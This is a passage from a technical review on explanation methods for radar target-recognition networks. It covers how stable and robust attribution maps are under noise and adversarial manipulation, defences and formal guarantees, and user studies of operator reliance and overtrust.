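The criteria still can't rule out a shared error. Suppose a network relies on a tank's shadow, and an analyst explains the network's predictions with integrated gradients and occlusion, both with black baselines. Each method could give similar maps for similar chips and different maps for different vehicles and networks. But both would give the nearly black shadow almost no importance. Agreement between the methods would be more convincing if one of them replaced the shadow with realistic clutter.

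Schuster and Boge acknowledge that a consistent explanation can still be wrong. Their study is conceptual, and they leave open how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correct explanations in tests where the answer is known.

### What counts as an important change in ATR?

Stability tests from other fields don't transfer directly to radar. For medical images, *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing with noise, small rotations and shifts, such as those a patient's movement might cause. When a vehicle turns, its radar shadow still points away from the radar, but rotating a SAR chip also rotates the shadow, to a direction that the radar's position doesn't allow.

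Turning the vehicle can change the image abruptly. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) examines measured images of SLICY, an MSTAR test object made of simple shapes such as cylinders. Three of its scattering centres disappeared when the viewing direction changed from 0.95° to 3.95°. If a network had relied on one of them at the first angle, a correct explanation map would have to mark something else at the second.

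*Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) separates whether an aircraft part exists from whether it gives a reliable radar return. A wing may still be there but reflect too weakly to see. Labels that record this distinction could help researchers judge whether explanations are stable. If an explanation map stops marking a wing, the change is reasonable when the wing's reflection has vanished, but researchers should find out why the map changed when the reflection is still strong.

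ATR researchers already test whether labels stay the same when conditions change. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a 2020 survey, describes tests with steeper depression angles, added noise, lower resolution and up to half of the target hidden. A good recogniser should still output the label "T-72" under many of these changes, but the explanation need not stay the same. For example, if something hides the turret, the explanation map shouldn't keep marking the turret's reflections.

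| Change | What a correct map should do |
|---|---|
| Second run on the same chip | Stay the same, apart from small sampling error |
| Chip cropped two pixels further left | Shift with the vehicle |
| Slight noise, with the class score unchanged | Usually stay much the same |
| Vehicle turned by 3° | Change if the network's evidence changes |
| Turret hidden | Stop marking the turret's reflections |

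A network can switch from one cue to another without changing its class score, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the evidence is the same. Researchers could check this by replacing the same part of the vehicle in both chips with realistic clutter. Suppose replacing the turret lowers the "T-72" score by 0.4 at one angle and by 0.1 after a small turn. A map that gives the turret the same importance both times would be stable but wrong. Average sensitivity doesn't show this, because it doesn't test what happens when the vehicle turns.

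### Stability in video

In video, a flickering heat map could distract an operator even if each frame's map is correct. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, measures the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps of neighbouring frames:

$$C=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{corr}(H_t,H_{t+1})$$

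$H_t$ is the map for frame $t$, and $T$ is the number of frames. The study also measures, between consecutive frames, how far the centre of importance moves and how much the top 20% of the map overlaps. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) uses similar measures of overlap and movement.

These measures can penalise a correct map in aerial video. If a truck moves 30 pixels between frames, a map that follows it will move too. Researchers should line up the frames on the truck before comparing the maps.

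Some software makes video explanations stable by design. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents INCX, which computes a full importance map for the first frame, then moves and resizes that map to follow the object in later frames. This saves a lot of computation, and the map will look steady. But if the detector first recognises a truck by its cab and later by its cargo bed, the moved map may still mark the cab as most important. Developers could detect this by computing a map from scratch every few seconds and comparing it with the moved one.

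## Does the explanation survive bad sensor data and deliberate manipulation?

The explanation often survives neither. In tests on photographs and medical images, slight corruption changed many attribution maps even when the label stayed the same. People can also deliberately alter an image to change the map without changing the label. A common defence protects the maps well but has made networks less accurate on ordinary images. Few such tests have used radar, so most of the evidence for ATR is indirect.

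Most of these tests measure only whether the new map resembles the map of the original image, not whether either map is correct.

### Three threats and two kinds of failure

Natural degradation includes noise, compression, bad weather and a new scene. For SAR, Zhou and colleagues also list moving parts on the vehicle, layover and partly hidden targets. A rare worst case is an unlucky combination of small changes that ordinary testing would probably miss. Deliberate alteration means that someone searches for such a combination.

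Any of these threats can change either the label or the map while leaving the other unchanged. The two failures have different consequences for a safety assessor.

| Threat | Label unchanged, map changed | Label changed, map unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural degradation | Operators may reject correct labels in bad conditions | Operators get no warning of a wrong label |
| Rare worst case | Tests with ordinary noise may overstate the map's reliability | The safety case needs an estimate of how often this happens |
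| Deliberate alteration | Somebody could hide a network's shortcut from an auditor | Somebody could make a forced error look like a normal decision |

A map can be correct and still fail in either way. A correct map has to change when something hides the evidence it marked. It can also stay the same when the label changes, because the same bright patch may support "truck" in one image and "bus" in a slightly altered copy. But an assessor can't count a map that stays the same as a safeguard against wrong labels.

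### Searching for the worst case

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measurements that cover both kinds of failure. One looks for the worst change in the map, and the other estimates how often failures occur. Both need only the network's outputs and the finished maps, so they work with almost any explanation method.

The first step is to decide whether the label has changed. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and an altered copy $x'$, they calculate:

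$$J=\max_{i\neq y}\big[f_i(x')-f_y(x')\big]$$

Here $f_i(x')$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$. If $J$ is negative, label $y$ still has the highest probability; otherwise, another class is at least as probable.

They then compare the two maps using the Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC), which is 1 when the maps have the same pattern. The two kinds of failure are:

$$\hat F=\{x' : \mathrm{PCC}<0.4,\ J<0\},\qquad \tilde F=\{x' : \mathrm{PCC}>0.6,\ J\ge 0\}$$

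All the altered copies must lie within a small distance of the original image. $\hat F$ contains the copies that keep the label but get a different map, and $\tilde F$ contains those that change the label but keep a similar map. A correlation between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as undecided.

A genetic algorithm searches for the worst case. It starts with about 1,000 slightly altered copies of the image and scores each one by how badly the explanation fails. It creates each new generation by mixing pixels from existing copies, choosing those with higher scores more often, and adding a few random changes. After several hundred generations, it returns the worst failure it has found.

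The genetic algorithm found much larger changes than random noise did. Each approach used 500,000 altered copies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the largest mean squared difference between maps averaged 42.4 with the genetic algorithm and 0.59 with random sampling. On photographs of faces, the figures were 3.2 and 0.013. A method with severe worst cases could therefore score well on average sensitivity, which also relies on random noise. The genetic algorithm can also miss the true worst case, so finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

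### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

A worst case may be so unlikely that it hardly matters in service, unless someone is looking for it. Huang and colleagues therefore also estimate the share of random alterations that cause a failure:

$$P_F(x)=\int \mathbf{1}[x'\in F]\;q(x')\,dx'$$

$F$ is either kind of failure, and $q$ is the distribution of the random alterations. In the experiments, every alteration within the allowed distance was equally likely.

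If only one copy in 100,000 fails, random sampling wastes nearly all its effort on copies that don't. Subset simulation divides the rare event into a series of more common ones:

$$P(F)=P(F_1)\prod_{i=2}^{m}P(F_i\mid F_{i-1})$$

$F_1$ includes every altered copy, each later set lies inside the one before, and the last set, $F_m$, contains only the failures. As an example with invented thresholds, suppose 100 of 1,000 random copies have maps whose correlation with the original is below 0.9. The method makes small random changes to those 100 and keeps only results that stay below 0.9, until it has 1,000 copies again. Of these, 100 fall below 0.75. If the fifth such step reaches 0.4, the estimated chance of failure is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000.

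On handwritten digits, the estimated chance of getting a different map with the same label was about one in 200,000. Huang and colleagues report that subset simulation needed 15,000 samples for this estimate, compared with 11.3 million for random sampling. The 15,000 appears to leave out the intermediate changes between samples, each of which also needs a new map, so the real reduction may be smaller. Even 15,000 maps would be impractical with a slow explanation method. D-RISE took 70 seconds to explain one YOLOv3 detection, so that many maps would take 12 days for a single image.

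No explanation method did best throughout the tests. On 100 digit images, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were least likely to produce a different map when the label stayed the same. When the label changed, all the methods did about equally well, with LRP slightly ahead.

Huang and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to cause mistakes. The table gives the average correlation, over 100 images, between the original map and the map in the worst case found.

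| Images | Training | Label unchanged (higher is better) | Label changed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Digits | Adversarial | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Faces | Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Faces | Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Adversarial training helped in every case, but on digits and CIFAR-10 the average worst case with an unchanged label was still below 0.4, which counted as a failure. On CIFAR-10, the estimated chance of hitting such a failure at random was almost zero after adversarial training. Random sensor noise would therefore very rarely cause one, but a deliberate search could still find one.

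The probabilities also need careful interpretation because the study appears to average their logarithms. Suppose the chance of failure is 50% for one image and one in ten billion for another. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about seven in a million, but the average failure rate is 25%. A safety assessor needs the average failure rate and a list of the images with the highest rates.

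### Corruption and manipulation of medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared ordinary corruption with deliberate manipulation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested ten explanation methods on eight networks, using skin images, chest X-rays and retinal scans. For ordinary corruption, they lowered the contrast, compressed the images as JPEG files or added speckle noise. For manipulation, they used 100 images per method and changed each pixel by at most 2/255 (two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale) while keeping the predicted label the same. They showed that an attacker can alter an explanation without changing the prediction or visibly changing the image.

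The researchers compared maps using the ordinary distance between them, SSIM and a new measure called convolution density agreement. The new measure first replaces each value with the average of a 3 × 3 block, then scales each map so that its values add up to 1. It then calculates:

$$\rho=1-\mathrm{JSD}(D_a\,\|\,D_b)$$

$D_a$ and $D_b$ are the two processed maps. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that don't overlap. If one map marks a single pixel and the other marks the pixel next to it, $\rho$ would be 0 without the averaging step. Averaging spreads each pixel over a 3 × 3 block, and the two blocks share six of their nine pixels, so $\rho$ is 0.67. This is useful for attribution maps because a shift of one pixel rarely matters to the person reading them.

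The table gives results for ResNet50 on the skin images. Higher scores mean that the map changed less. The model's accuracy on undisturbed images was 91%.

| Disturbance | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++, agreement | Grad-CAM++, SSIM | SmoothGrad, agreement | SmoothGrad, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
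| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Manipulation | 91% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Grad-CAM++ performed fairly well under ordinary corruption but poorly under manipulation, so a good result on noisy images doesn't show that a method would withstand an adversary. Repetto and colleagues consider SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks overall, partly because its maps also changed the least when measured by ordinary distance. With JPEG compression, that distance was 9.6 for SmoothGrad and 25.9 for Grad-CAM++.

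SmoothGrad's scores are suspiciously similar for a slight loss of contrast and for deliberate manipulation, though. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two runs on the same image would also give somewhat different maps. Part of the measured change could be this randomness, and comparing two runs on the undisturbed image would show how much.

The results for ordinary corruption also seem to cover every test image, including those whose predicted label changed. Speckle noise cut accuracy from 91% to 73%, so at least 18% of the images received a different label, and some of their maps may have changed because the prediction did. Lower contrast gives a cleaner comparison because ConvNeXt was still 93% accurate, but the SSIM for its Grad-CAM maps was only 0.60.

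For vision transformers, the best method depended on both the disturbance and the measure. On one transformer, ViT, maps from AttnLRP (a version of LRP for transformers) changed far less when the skin images were manipulated than maps from the gradient-based LibraGrad (SSIM of 0.95 versus 0.59). With JPEG compression, AttnLRP still scored higher on SSIM (0.76 versus 0.42), but LibraGrad scored higher on agreement (0.79 versus 0.59).

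These numbers don't carry over directly to radar. Every SAR image contains speckle, which is unusual in skin photographs, so a SAR network has already learned to work with some of it. A more relevant radar test would use speckle that differs from the speckle in the training data, for example by using a different sensor or different image processing.

### Defending the map

Several research groups have built defences for explanations. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) compares some of these with ordinary adversarial training, which tries to protect only the label. The tests used CIFAR-10 photographs, a small ResNet20 network and Grad-CAM maps. The attacker knew everything about the network and could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

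Ordinary adversarial training worked best. In one test, the attacker tried to keep the label but replace the explanation map with a plain square. None of these attacks succeeded against the three standard versions of adversarial training. The researchers set the cut-off for success using the judgments of seven people, who had marked sample maps as close to the square or not.

Most of the special defences failed this test. Versions of adversarial training designed to protect the map as well took up to six times as long per round, with little or no benefit. Hahnemann and colleagues don't know why protecting the label also protects the map.

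Every defence tested reduced accuracy on unaltered images, by 5 to 22 percentage points. The three standard versions reduced it from at least 91.6% to between 74.6% and 79.8%, a loss of about 12 to 17 points. The same loss in an ATR system would mean about 120 to 170 more wrong labels in every 1,000 ordinary detections. An assessor would have to weigh those errors against the risk that somebody manipulates the maps.

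The defence also protected the map much better than the label. When an attacker tried only to change the label, an undefended network got every image wrong, while networks trained with the standard versions of adversarial training got just over 40% right. Results were similar when the attacker also tried to keep the map unchanged, so more than half of the attacks could still cause a wrong label, and the map might look normal.

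A defence could also appear to work simply because it makes the network produce the same map for every image, which nobody could then manipulate. To rule this out, Hahnemann and colleagues compared the maps of unaltered images before and after training. The three standard versions changed these maps only slightly, but this doesn't show that the original maps were correct.

The defence worked even when the attacker's goal differed from the one used in training. Networks trained to resist a false map that highlighted the left half of the image also resisted attempts to highlight the right half. This is encouraging, but the study covered only one small network, one explanation method and images of 32 × 32 pixels.

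### What a formal guarantee covers

Formal verification calculates provable limits on the network's output for every image in a defined set, including images that nobody has tested. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) applies this to explanations with a method called ViTaX.

The user first chooses a dangerous wrong class. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is worse than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. In ATR, an assessor might choose "T-72" as the wrong class for an image of a truck. ViTaX then looks for a set of pixels that can change without causing that particular mistake:

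1. Calculate how strongly each pixel affects the score of the wrong class, and rank the pixels from strongest to weakest.
2. Take the top half of the ranking. Let all these pixels change at once, each by up to $\epsilon$, while the other pixels stay fixed.
3. Calculate limits on the score of each class over every possible image of this kind.
4. If the correct class always stays ahead of the wrong one, try more pixels. If not, try fewer.
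5. Repeat until the largest group that passes the test is clear.

The test in step 4 is:

$$l_{y,A}>u_{t,A}$$

$A$ is the group of pixels, $l_{y,A}$ is the lowest possible score for the correct class $y$, and $u_{t,A}$ is the highest possible score for the wrong class $t$. Each step halves the range, so an image of 784 pixels needs only about ten rounds.

ViTaX took an average of 12 seconds for a digit image and 47 seconds for a traffic sign. VeriX, an earlier method that checks every wrong class instead of one, took 700 and 1,536 seconds.

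The guarantee covers only one image, one wrong class and changes of up to $\epsilon$ in the chosen pixels. Even if the truck's score stays above the T-72's, a third class such as "bulldozer" could score higher than both. ViTaX also doesn't guarantee that an attribution map would stay the same, because it certifies only the order of two class scores. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work by Wicker and colleagues that certifies the stability of gradient-based maps under small changes.

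A large group of pixels in the result is reassuring because it means that many pixels can change without causing the mistake. A small group can mean that the decision is fragile, even though it may look like a focused explanation. Wang and colleagues treat an empty group as a sign of fragility, but they count small groups as a strength when they compare ViTaX with other methods.

The largest network tested with ViTaX had 693,802 parameters and classified handwritten digits. Each result took about a minute, with $\epsilon$ set to about 0.10 or 0.22 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The results for this network and the other complex ones rely on a calculation from research on probabilistic analysis, so they shouldn't count as absolute proofs. The smallest network in the Sandia study of SAR chips is within the range of sizes tested, but the largest was over 190 times the size of the digit network.

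### Why a pixel limit does not cover a new scene

A minor physical change in a scene can cause large changes in pixel values. Suppose a bright reflection on a truck has a value of 0.9 and the ground beside it has a value of 0.1. If the truck appears one pixel further left, a pixel at the edge of the reflection can change by 0.8, which is eight times a limit of 0.10 on pixel changes. If the truck turns a few degrees, the reflection can disappear completely.

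Rain or a new scene would also change nearly all the pixels outside the vehicle. A ViTaX guarantee that covers only the truck's pixels wouldn't apply, because it assumes the rest of the image stays fixed. Accuracy collapsed in the scene-change test on ATRNet-STAR, which involved changes of this kind.

Raising the pixel limit $\epsilon$ does not help. If every pixel could change by 0.8, the allowed images might include a perfect picture of a tank. An accurate recogniser should no longer output "truck" for that picture, so the guarantee would have to fail. Even a small limit also allows many patterns that no radar could record.

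A similar problem affects guarantees that come from classifying many copies of an image with random noise added. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), which reports tests on 500 MSTAR chips, notes that the noisy copies often lose the structure of the original.

 

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* uses computer-generated views of the vehicle instead of noisy copies. These views better match the changes a real radar would record, but the method tests the label and not the explanation.

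For real changes in the scene or sensor, an assessor therefore needs failure rates measured over a stated range of conditions, such as radar angles, noise levels and types of ground. These rates would cover conditions that the system will actually meet, though they would not be proofs.

### Tests on radar images

Published tests of explanations under these threats seem to be scarce for radar, and none of the studies above used infrared or aerial images. In SAR research, "robustness" usually refers to the predicted label rather than the explanation. *ARMOR* (2026), for example, defines it as accuracy under attack, and argues that SAR classifiers are especially sensitive because the images are noisy and low in contrast. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) suggests that researchers are starting to study how speckle affects a network's internal workings.

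*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) comes closer to the tests an assessor would need. It covers five networks, uses MSTAR images of vehicles and satellite radar images of three types of ship, and includes LRP maps for selected examples.

Some of the maps changed along with the label. When an ordinary network mislabelled altered images of container ships, its maps marked the background instead of the ship. After adversarial training, the network labelled the same images correctly and its maps stayed much the same. In other examples, such as ZIL trucks that the ordinary network mislabelled as 2S1 guns, the maps changed only a little, so an operator couldn't rely on a strange-looking map to reveal a wrong label.

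The researchers also concluded that adversarial training led the networks to use the target's strong reflections instead of the background. The maps fit that conclusion, but they are a small selection, and LRP can assign more relevance to a feature because it is bright.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point here, much less than in the Karlsruhe study, but it protected only against much smaller changes. The defended networks still labelled about 70% to 90% of the MSTAR chips correctly when each pixel could change by 1/255. At 3/255, the protection almost completely failed. The Karlsruhe team defended against changes of up to 8/255, so the small loss of accuracy on radar may just reflect a weaker defence.

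None of this gives an assessor a failure rate for explanations of radar images. Researchers could measure one by repeating the Genoa tests on ATRNet-STAR, with realistic changes in speckle, resolution and interference. They should report results separately for chips that kept their label and chips that didn't. They should also run each explanation method twice on the undisturbed chips to measure how much its explanations vary through randomness alone.

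## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Attribution maps help people find faults in a recogniser more reliably than they help people decide what is in an image. When people classified images with help from software, the maps often made no difference, and some made people more likely to accept the software's mistakes. In one recent study, though, radiologists did better with the maps. The closest test to radar ATR used sonar images, and the maps slowed operators down without making them more accurate.

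### What counts as a better decision

When an operator reviews detections, the outcomes to measure are how many final decisions are right, how long they take, and whether the operator relies on the software appropriately, accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) uses "overreliance" for accepting wrong output or leaving a decision to the software when a person should make it. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output.

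Relying too little on an automated system can also kill people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Trust is a willingness to rely on something, which is different from actually relying on it. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) reports experiments at the US National Intelligence University in which people said they relied more on software's advice when it came with more explanation, but their decisions showed no such increase. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, separates the understanding people report from the understanding a test reveals. A test could, for example, have an operator who claims to understand a recogniser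 predict its label for a new chip.

Few researchers test explanations with users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three major machine-learning conferences. The survey found that 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a user study. The team also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners. Only four had run a user study to evaluate their explanations, yet 26 said explanations had helped at least moderately.

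### One hundred images

An invented example shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of usability. A recogniser labels vehicles in 100 images as either "air defence" or "other", and gets 90 right. An operator then accepts or rejects each label. Because there are only two classes, rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer.

| Outcome | Labels only | Labels and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 75 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
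| System errors caught | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Right final decisions | 83 | 88 |

The heat maps raise overall accuracy from 83% to 88%, but the number of system errors that the operator misses triples, from two to six. Overall accuracy still rises because correct labels are nine times as common as wrong ones, and the operator accepts nine more correct labels while missing four more errors.

A missed error may be a bus marked as a missile launcher, while a wrongly rejected label may only require a second look. Suppose a missed error is $c$ times as bad as a wrong rejection. The total harm is then $15 + 2c$ without the maps and $6 + 6c$ with them, so the maps increase the total harm if $c$ is greater than 2.25.

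The recogniser's error rate, $p$, matters too. If the operator's habits stay the same, the maps change the share of right decisions by:

$$0.10(1-p) - 0.40p = 0.10 - 0.50p$$

This is a gain of five percentage points with 10% errors, zero with 20%, and a loss of ten points with 40%. Recognisers can become much less accurate in new scenes, as they did on ATRNet-STAR, so maps that improved decisions in a trial could make them worse in the field.

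An operator who accepted every label would get 90 right, more than in either column. A trial should therefore also compare the operator with the software alone.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found the same pattern in real decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made people more willing to accept the AI's correct suggestions but less likely to reject its wrong ones. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

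### Tests with military and intelligence users

The best available evidence for ATR comes from naval mine hunting. Synthetic aperture sonar builds an image of the seabed from sound echoes, much as SAR does with radar. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), operators classified sonar images with help ranging from none to ATR labels with heat maps. A companion paper, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists the measures as probability of classification, probability of a false alarm, time taken and operators' opinions.

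The heat maps didn't improve the classifications, and they lengthened response times. Half of the operators still saw some use in them, so a questionnaire alone could have made the maps look worthwhile. The two papers report the same findings and probably describe the same tests, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of a real AI targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed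 information. The team found no sign that participants deferred to the AI automatically.

This shows that explanatory detail can change military decisions, but not that it improves them. Willingness to approve a strike measures acceptance of the recommendations, and more acceptance is better only if they are right. The detail also differed from a heat map. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes it as three points of source data. An operator can't check a highlighted patch against other reports the way they can check a piece of intelligence.

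Kahn and colleagues used a task closer to ATR. In their survey experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 demographically similar members of the public in nine countries. Their military education may be the reason, but the experiment can't prove it. The experiment tested advice without varying the explanation, so it provides no evidence about heat maps, though its method could be used to test them.

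Hood's results are more favourable to explanations. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were more explainable, and also when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose. Part of the benefit may therefore come from controlling the display rather than from the explanation's content.

People may also ignore the software completely, in which case an explanation can't help them. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that users don't necessarily consider an AI aid's output at all.

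### Tests with photographs and medical images

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts exceed 47 because one study could find different effects under different conditions. Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from the counts, which don't reflect how large or consistent the effects were.

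The task mattered more than the explanation method:

| Task | Usual effect of the maps |
|---|---|
| Finding a bias or fault in the AI | Helpful, though not always sufficient |
| Learning to tell similar categories apart | Helpful in a later test |
| Understanding why the AI confuses two similar classes | No help |
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying medical or sonar images as an expert | Usually no benefit |

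Müller's explanation is that a map shows where the network found its evidence, but not how it interpreted that evidence. A developer who suspects that a recogniser uses the grass needs to know where the evidence came from. An operator deciding whether a tank is a T-72 is probably already looking at the turret, and highlighting it doesn't show whether it belongs to a T-72.

Heat maps might be more useful for finding objects in a large scene. Older research on visual inspection found that correctly highlighting the relevant area consistently improved performance. But the heat-map studies of target detection couldn't separate the map's benefit from the AI's, so Müller left them out. An ATR detector already draws a box around each object, so a heat map may add little to the search.

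None of the reviewed studies appears to have used radar. Eight used specialist images (six medical, one sonar and one of chess positions). At least 62% of the studies recruited laypeople, and only about 9% used experts in the subject of the images.

Medical studies have found both harm and benefit from explanations. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, which Müller describes, maps improved doctors' accuracy when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. The equivalent in ATR would be maps that help operators confirm real tanks but also lead them to mistake some rocks for tanks.

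A later study by Senoner and colleagues, described in Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), was more encouraging. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with attribution maps than with the black-box system alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, which is good evidence that maps can improve reliance in both directions. But radiologists read X-rays every day, and an operator may find a highlighted patch on a SAR chip much harder to judge.

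### Why convincing maps can cause overtrust

People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent, without judging what the explanation contains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that found this. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least. Müller describes a related problem. When a map highlights a sensible part of the image, people tend to infer that the label is correct, but the map may highlight a truck even when the recogniser has mislabelled it as a tank.

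Maps can also shift trust in the wrong direction. In a study by Cau and colleagues that Müller reviews, maps made people agree more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

A tidy map may be especially persuasive. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a score for legibility, meaning how easy a map is to read. It keeps the most important 20% of pixels and calculates:

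$$\text{MST-C} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}\cdot\frac{|V|}{L}$$

$|V|$ is the number of pixels kept, $A$ is the area of the smallest convex outline around them, and $L$ is the length of the shortest set of lines that connects them all. The score is high when the pixels form one tight cluster. On ResNet34, Grad-CAM averaged 265 and integrated gradients averaged 116.

Mesgari and colleagues state that the score is unrelated to whether a map is correct. Legibility still matters, because an operator can't use a correct map that looks like scattered dots, but it should count only after the map passes faithfulness tests.

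Usability tests can reward persuasion in the same way. Suppose the heat maps in the 100-image example came from an edge detector, which ignores the network. If operators found them just as convincing, accuracy would still rise from 83% to 88%, and the edge detector would pass as a useful explanation. Müller found signs of this in a few real studies where people with maps did better than the AI alone. In some of these, distorted or deliberately uninformative maps led to similar improvements.

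Usability testers should therefore include a placebo, such as a map made for a different image, and report results separately for correct and wrong labels. They also need enough wrong labels to estimate precisely how often operators catch them. If operators catch 4 errors out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users do something, such as explain why a recommendation might be wrong, before they accept it. Systems can also show similar labelled examples, which usually did better than attribution maps in the studies Müller reviewed. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on tables and text, described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), examples were the only kind of explanation that improved overall performance. An ATR display could show known T-72s imaged from the same angle beside the new chip for the operator to compare.

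*Beyond Proxy Metrics* also proposes using AI models that read text and images in place of human participants, which would make such tests much cheaper. On one of its two reliance tasks, the models were already so accurate without advice that advice could do little to improve their accuracy. If a model needs less help than an operator does, its results are weak evidence about what would help the operator.

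### Time pressure

Reading a heat map takes time beyond what the software needs to compute it. If the map adds three seconds to each decision, an operator with 200 detections to review spends ten more minutes.

People under time pressure may also rely on software more. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured this in pathology, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's advice) to 1 (following it completely). Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, over 280 assessments in each condition. The participants' confidence hardly changed, so they may not have noticed they were relying on the AI more. The difference in reliance is small, and the study did not measure the effect of explanations.

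*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that more reliance on AI was worse, though this isn't always the case. The study measured how often people adopted good advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a right first answer after bad advice. Time pressure reduced both rates, whether the help came from LIME or generative AI, and overall accuracy also fell.

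A test without a time limit can also miss differences between ways of presenting an AI's recommendation. In the first experiment of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people saw the recommendation before making their own decision, after it, or in a mixture of the two. Accuracy was similar in all three groups when people had plenty of time, but differed significantly when they had to hurry.

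Sources disagree about how much time military operators have in practice. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted on Schneier on Security, mentions reports that users of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the first reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect.

### Image analysts and general operators

A trained image analyst can compare a map with their own reading of the image, but an operator without that training has less to compare it with and may follow the software. In *AI Knows Best?*, novices followed the AI, while experts were more likely to reject its correct suggestions. The novices were more accurate overall because the AI was usually right, but they also accepted more of its errors. Hood found that people who considered themselves non-experts accepted more recommendations when the format changed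 each time.

Analysts and operators may need different maps. Müller found only one study that examined subject expertise, by Famiglini and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for bone fractures. The more experienced radiologists benefited from finer detail, while the less experienced did better with an ordinary heat map than with one that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present. This is a good reason to test analysts and operators separately, although one study of X-rays can't determine the best display for radar.

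Telling operators about the recogniser's typical mistakes may help more than explaining each label. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes an early experiment in which the instructions for a simulated decision aid explained that it could raise false alarms because the shading from a tree sometimes looks like a person. People's trust and reliance depended on whether they had a good explanation for the aid's errors. Instructions could similarly tell SAR operators about ghost gun barrels, or about radar angles missing from the training data.

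### Do operators need explanations?

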